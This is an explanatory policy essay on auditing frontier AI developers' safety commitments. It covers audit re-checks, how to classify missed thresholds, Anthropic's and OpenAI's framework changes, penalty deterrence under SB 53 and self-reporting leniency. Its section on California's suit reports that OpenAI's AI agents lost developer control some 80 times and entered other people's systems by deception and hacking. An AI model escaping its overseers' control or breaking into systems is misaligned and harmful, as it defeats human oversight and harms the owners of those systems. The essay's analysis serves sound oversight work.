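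Re-checks would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. A team there could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each audit had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, a team that falsified all 15 would have about a 96% chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.8^15). An AI auditor might do only three reviews a year, and at the same rate would have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8^3). With so few audits, a regulator could re-check part of every one that concerns a close determination.

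Until a law creates such a system, a developer could do some of this voluntarily. It could let a body like the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the auditor instead of only approving the company's choice. It could also pay the full fee in advance and sign a three-year contract that it can't cancel because of the findings.

### Secrecy, cost, scarce expertise and false comfort

Developers object most to the risk of leaks, which is real. Homewood and colleagues recommend the precautions that banks and defence companies use, such as vetting reviewers, recording every file they open, giving each reviewer access to only part of the material, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Developers already accept some of this. Anthropic holds an outside certificate for its information security, and OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls. The objection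 is also weaker for a compliance audit than for a repeat test of a model. An auditor needs logs and drafts, but not the model's weights, to check whether staff ran a test on time and reported every result.

Cost is a stronger objection to outside audits for small developers than for large ones. A company can save time by appointing one person to deal with the auditor, and by doing an internal review first so that it doesn't pay the auditor to find problems it could have found itself. A regulator could also exempt small developers from a full audit unless one of their models came close to a threshold.

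The shortage of expertise will take longer to fix. Few people understand both frontier models and auditing, and the developers compete to hire many of them. Teams that combine specialists from each field help. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation scheme with specialist certificates. It also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects accounting firms in the US, with the power to withdraw accreditation. This body could also run the re-checks. But if demand for audits grows faster than the supply of good auditors, companies will find somebody willing to sign off on their audits, and the scheme could make weak audits look respectable.

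A weak audit can be worse than none because it gives people less reason to ask questions, as TÜV SÜD's declaration certifying the dam at Brumadinho did for those who relied on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse when those assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding about one version of a model might lapse when the developer gives it better tools. Stating the assurance level and listing the evidence the auditor couldn't see would also help, although many readers will look only for the word "compliant". The auditor should put the model version, the date and the most important gap in the evidence in the same sentence as the result, and the contract should forbid the company from quoting one without the others.

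## Judging a missed trigger and deciding the response

When an audit finds that an operator didn't carry out a required response, a regulator or the operator's board has to decide how serious the failure is and what to do about it. An operator that ignored a clear threshold deserves different treatment from one that judged a hard case carefully and got it wrong, even if both left out the same safeguard.

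### Classifying the finding

Most findings fit one of four descriptions.

| Finding | Evidence that supports it | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear breach | The text had one reasonable meaning, the facts staff already had met it, and nobody signed a permitted exception | The operator carries out the response immediately and may face a penalty |
| Defensible reading of unclear text | Staff wrote down their reading before they saw the result, or had applied it to earlier cases | The operator rewrites the clause and follows the stricter reading until then |
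| Reasonable judgement that proved wrong | The record shows what staff knew, which objections they answered and what allowance they made for error | The operator carries out the response and improves the test, without a penalty |
| Threshold changed before it could apply | The version history shows a change while the indicator was close to the old threshold | The operator publishes what the old text would have required and why it made the change |

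To choose between them, the auditor can work through these questions in order:

1. Which version of the commitment was in force when the operator first had the evidence? The auditor applies that version, even if the operator has since replaced it. If a new version took effect between the evidence and the decision, the auditor examines the change before anything else.
2. Would every reasonable reading of that version have required the response, on the facts staff then had? If so, the finding is a clear breach. The operator's motive affects the penalty but not the classification.
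3. If only some readings required it, when did staff write down theirs? If they did so only after the result, the auditor reports that the reading has no support in the records and gives the reading that seems most natural.
4. If the dispute is about whether the indicator had reached the threshold, would a competent specialist have accepted the operator's judgement? The auditor can give a specialist the same papers, with everything dated after the decision removed. A judgement that the specialist finds careless belongs closer to a breach than to an honest mistake.

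A judgement can stop being reasonable as evidence builds up. At Davis-Besse, blaming the boric acid on leaking flanges was reasonable at first, but not by late 2001. The auditor should therefore determine when a judgement stopped being reasonable, because the penalty may depend on how long the operator kept to it after that.

A regulator also needs a separate measure of how much a missed trigger mattered, because its classification is a poor guide to the danger. Anthropic's three-day testing overrun was a breach or close to one, depending on how the policy's ambiguous definition of the interval is read, but it probably harmed nobody. A reasonable judgement that proved wrong could leave a dangerous model without safeguards for months.

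### How the NRC grades a finding

Since 2000, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has graded most inspection findings by how much they raised the yearly chance of core damage, an accident in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break down.

| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator fixes the problem under its own programme |
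| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection and closer oversight |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | The most intensive inspection, with senior NRC managers involved |

Suppose a backup pump is broken for 30 days before anyone notices. The plant's risk model combines the chances of the many sequences of failures that could lead to core damage, and with the pump out of action the total rises by 6 in 100,000 a year. The fault lasted for only part of the year, so the added risk is

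0.00006 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.000005,

or about 5 in a million, which is white. The same fault would be green if it had lasted five days and yellow if it had lasted a year. An operator that disagrees can bring its own calculation to a conference with the NRC before the colour becomes final.

The NRC deals with deliberate violations and failures to report separately from its colour ratings, because misleading an inspector may stop the inspector from doing the job without adding to the calculated risk. At Davis-Besse, the NRC graded the damaged reactor head red in 2003. In 2005 it proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest up to then, partly because the operator had given it incomplete and inaccurate information.

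AI has no comparable scale. The nuclear scale depends on an agreed bad outcome, a model of the steps that lead to it, and decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers worry about several outcomes, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have no common unit for measuring them. Some of the steps to these outcomes depend on attackers, who change their plans when a safeguard blocks them. Failure data also go out of date quickly, because developers replace their models every few months.

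Anthropic's experience with biology shows how far away such a scale is. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Without knowing whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer can't calculate how much risk a missing safeguard added.

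A regulator can still rank findings roughly by asking how long the safeguard was missing, how many people could use the model, what other protections were working, and whether anyone could undo the harm. A filter that failed for six hours on a model with 20 internal users matters less than one that was missing for three weeks from a public product. Two assessors could rank each case separately and publish any disagreement. Using the NRC's colours for these rankings would be a mistake, since readers might assume the rankings were calculated.

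### Comparing two versions of a threshold

A changed threshold is the hardest finding to judge, because operators are usually entitled to change voluntary commitments and some changes are improvements.

The auditor starts by listing every clause of the old version and checking whether the operator kept, strengthened, weakened or deleted it, or moved it to a document with less force. A moved clause is easy to miss because the promise is still in print, even though failing to keep it is no longer a breach. An operator's own marked-up comparison helps with small edits. Anthropic's version log includes one for each of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. A mark-up of a rewrite would be nearly unreadable, so the auditor has to compare those versions by hand.

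Next, the auditor puts the change on a timeline with the test results, marking when the change first appeared in a draft, when somebody approved it, and when staff first saw results close to the old threshold. The date the new version took effect is less informative than any of these. If the draft came before the results, they can't have prompted the change, though staff may have expected them.

The auditor then asks for the reason for the change, preferably in a memo written at the time, and has the operator apply both versions to its newest results. If both versions require the same response, the change made no difference to that model. If only the old one requires a response, the operator has avoided an obligation, whatever its motive. Keeping the old version in force for any model whose tests began before the change would remove most of the temptation to make such a change.

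### Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's account of the change and thezvi's reading of the new text.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for more capable models | Fixed safety levels, with the higher ones largely undefined | A "strong argument" that the risk is under control |
| Automated research | Threshold at fully automating an entry-level researcher's work | Threshold at fitting two years of progress into one |
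| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered, along with chemical and biological ones | Dropped |
| Growth in computing power | Checkpoints that called for new tests | Dropped |
| Sabotage by AI models | No category of its own | A new category, which Risk Reports cover |

The change that drew most attention was that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

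Anthropic gave three reasons. It had expected that crossing a capability threshold would be clear enough to persuade governments and rivals to act, but its models approached the thresholds without clearly passing them. Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards were more than one company could achieve alone. RAND has described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but this would have undermined the policy's intent.

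Critics accept some of these facts but reject the conclusion. According to thezvi, the old levels were useful because Anthropic had to do what it had promised, even if that became expensive, or admit that it hadn't. Requiring a "strong argument" doesn't constrain Anthropic in the same way, because Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He also objects that the policy no longer contains a check that a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic stopped preparing to be able to pause. He quotes Peter Wildeford, who thinks that if Anthropic leads the field and doesn't meet the rules it recommends to everyone, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

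In defense of the policy, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argues that Risk Reports will be more candid because they can't block a release by themselves. That is plausible, since staff have less reason to soften a report that doesn't itself stop a release, but a candid report protects the public only if somebody acts on it.

For an auditor, the timing of the change to the research threshold is the most troubling part. Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one two weeks after its close determination on Claude Opus 4.6. Otherwise, it would have had to make the same judgement about its next model, with even less room for doubt.

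Several facts count against calling this avoidance. Anthropic disclosed how close the model was to the threshold. A rewrite of this size must have begun well before 10 February, though only the drafts could show when the research threshold changed. The new sabotage category largely keeps the response that the old threshold required, a reasoned case about the risks of misaligned models. In November, nine months after writing the higher threshold, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold, so the new level was attainable.

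On the public evidence, the research threshold belongs in the fourth category, thresholds that changed before they could apply. The promise to pause was also withdrawn before it came due, so neither change was a breach. The changes still did harm, because people had relied on the old promises and, according to thezvi, some had made important decisions based on them. An auditor should report the changes prominently, because an audit of compliance with version 3.0 alone would not reveal them.

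### The May 2026 change to the weapons threshold

Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026 and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic made its close determination on Mythos 5 the next month, and the timing alone justifies further scrutiny.

The change in wording made the threshold easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. The February text, as thezvi quotes it, required the potential for damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19, which he called a super high threshold. The current text requires only harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. But it also requires the model to be able to stand in for very rare experts, and a model could help a team a great deal without being able to do that. Whether the threshold as a whole rose or fell depends on which part a model like Mythos 5 would fail to meet.

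Anthropic's only explanation in its public log is one line saying the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". That reason is sensible but too general to test. An auditor would ask who proposed the new wording, what they knew about Mythos 5 at the time, and whether specialists applying the February text to the same evidence would have reached the same result. If the result would have been the same, the timing of the revision doesn't matter. Until someone makes that comparison, an auditor can neither call the change avoidance nor rule it out.

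### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the existing thresholds, and the company described the tighter measures as more than a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in.

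The order of events so far is in OpenAI's favour. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework, so it applied the old threshold to the model that had helped prompt the change. When the new version appears, an auditor should check whether Astra would still count as Critical and whether Critical would still require a halt. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a section on how the company approves updates. If the same process applies to the rewrite, an auditor can check whether OpenAI followed it.

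In the meantime, OpenAI has announced rules outside the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company said staff would halt a process if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a security alert was false. In November it described a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An auditor could test both by timing them. But SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, and a court might not treat an announcement on a company's website as part of that framework, so it matters whether the new text includes these rules.

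Critics can't yet assess the rewrite itself, but OpenAI's previous one suggests checking whether any thresholds have been removed, since a company can truthfully call a new version stricter even when they have. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for "sufficiently" minimising risk, but stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, as one of the framework's categories. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, agreed that society has to deal with much of that risk, but argued that no societal response could cope with the Critical level in OpenAI's first version. It added that a company has to track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

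### Whether the penalty exceeds the gain

For a company that only weighs costs against gains, a penalty deters a breach if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that an authority detects and proves the breach, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by not responding.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, publish a required document or report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If the required response would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 2% of what the developer saves by not responding, even if detection were certain. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected penalty would be at most $200,000, and the penalty would have to exceed $250 million to deter the breach.

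The table applies the same $50 million gain to other penalties.

| Penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | Up to $1 million | Impossible, as it would exceed 100% |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | Up to $3 million | Impossible |
| EU AI Act, for a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover | Up to 3% of turnover, or $300 million | Over 17% |
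| General Motors' forfeiture over the ignition switch | $900 million | Over 5.6% |

The Attorney General might prove several violations, such as one for each missing safeguard or misleading statement. At the full penalty for each violation, expected penalties would exceed the gain only with 51 violations if detection were certain, or 251 if the chance of detection were one in five. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long failure might be one violation or many.

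The formula leaves out the customers, staff and government contracts a developer could lose if caught ignoring its own threshold, and the private lawsuits it could face. If these costs and the fine came to $200 million, a detection chance above 25% would be enough to deter it. Many people at AI companies also want to keep their promises regardless of the fine. The calculation is most useful for companies without that motive, and SB 53's penalty is far too small to deter them.

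Better audits help by raising p, the chance of detection. If they raised it from 5% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter a $50 million gain would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. But as long as the maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, no amount of auditing would make the fine a deterrent on its own.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's first big case over AI agents that escaped their developer's control relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A claim-by-claim summary in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) also lists no claim under SB 53.

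The unfair competition claim is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, that its agents got into other people's systems by deception, and that it developed highly capable models without matching safeguards. The nuisance claim is that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer. The state's examples beyond Hugging Face include an agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026).

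The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. That resembles a breach of SB 53, but the older laws probably suit the state better. A case under SB 53 would have to show that OpenAI broke its published framework or another specific duty in the Act. In an unfair competition case, the state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew. The state can also ask for more than a fine, and it is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits.

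The fines may be small, but the total can depend far more on how a court counts violations than on the maximum for each one. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI admitted as one violation by both defendants, the total would be about $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications.

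Taking back profits wouldn't deter a breach by itself either, because a company that isn't always caught still comes out ahead on average. If a court took back the whole $50 million gain in the earlier example and added a $1 million fine, the chance of detection would have to exceed 98% to deter the breach.

In a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), OpenAI objected to being singled out and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour by agents. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney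 General's office several times. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

The evidence from the case may be its most valuable result for classifying what happened. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could lead to a court order for better monitoring, and that the exchange of documents before trial could produce a fuller account of events. Those documents might show when staff recognised each loss of control and which policy they thought applied. Myrow notes that the public could miss out on this evidence if the parties settle before trial.

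### Reduced penalties for operators that report themselves

OpenAI's own count of its losses of control became one of the most quoted facts in the case against it. Other developers' lawyers have probably noticed, and some may now advise their clients not to count such incidents.

US environmental regulators have tried to solve this problem. Under a policy that the EPA adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company that finds and reports its own violation can avoid the whole of the penalty for seriousness, or three-quarters of it if it found the violation by chance and not through a systematic audit. The main conditions are:

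- The company reports within 21 days of discovery, which begins when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred.
- It reports before the government or somebody else would probably have found the violation.
- It normally corrects the violation within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another.
- It hasn't had the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years.
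- The violation caused no serious actual harm.

The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. Without this power, a company could delay an expensive response, keep the savings and report itself later.

A discount for self-reporting needn't weaken deterrence. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can set the reduced penalty just below the expected penalty for staying silent. Suppose the full penalty is $300 million and the chance of detection is one in five, so silence costs $60 million on average. If the penalty for self-reporting is $55 million, reporting is cheaper than silence, and a breach that gains $50 million still doesn't pay. With the same chance of detection, silence under SB 53's maximum penalty costs $200,000 on average for one violation, and a discount on that would hardly cover the legal fees for preparing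 the report.

Companies that report their own violations do seem to improve. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that under the EPA's policy, regulators shifted their attention away from companies that had reported violations and committed to police themselves. Those companies later improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that the lighter scrutiny was justified. But the companies had chosen to report, so some may already have been improving.

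*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, explains when such commitments work. At industrial sites regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, companies were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Leniency therefore works best alongside inspections and least well for companies with poor compliance records.

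A similar policy for AI developers could borrow most of the EPA's conditions. Anthropic's list of its own lapses in 2024 would probably have qualified if a law had applied then. OpenAI's count of more than 80 might not have, because the company apparently gave it to the Attorney General during an investigation. The EPA's definition of discovery would be especially useful, since SB 53 has none. Before receiving any discount, the developer should also have to carry out the overdue response, including pausing use of the model if the commitment required that.
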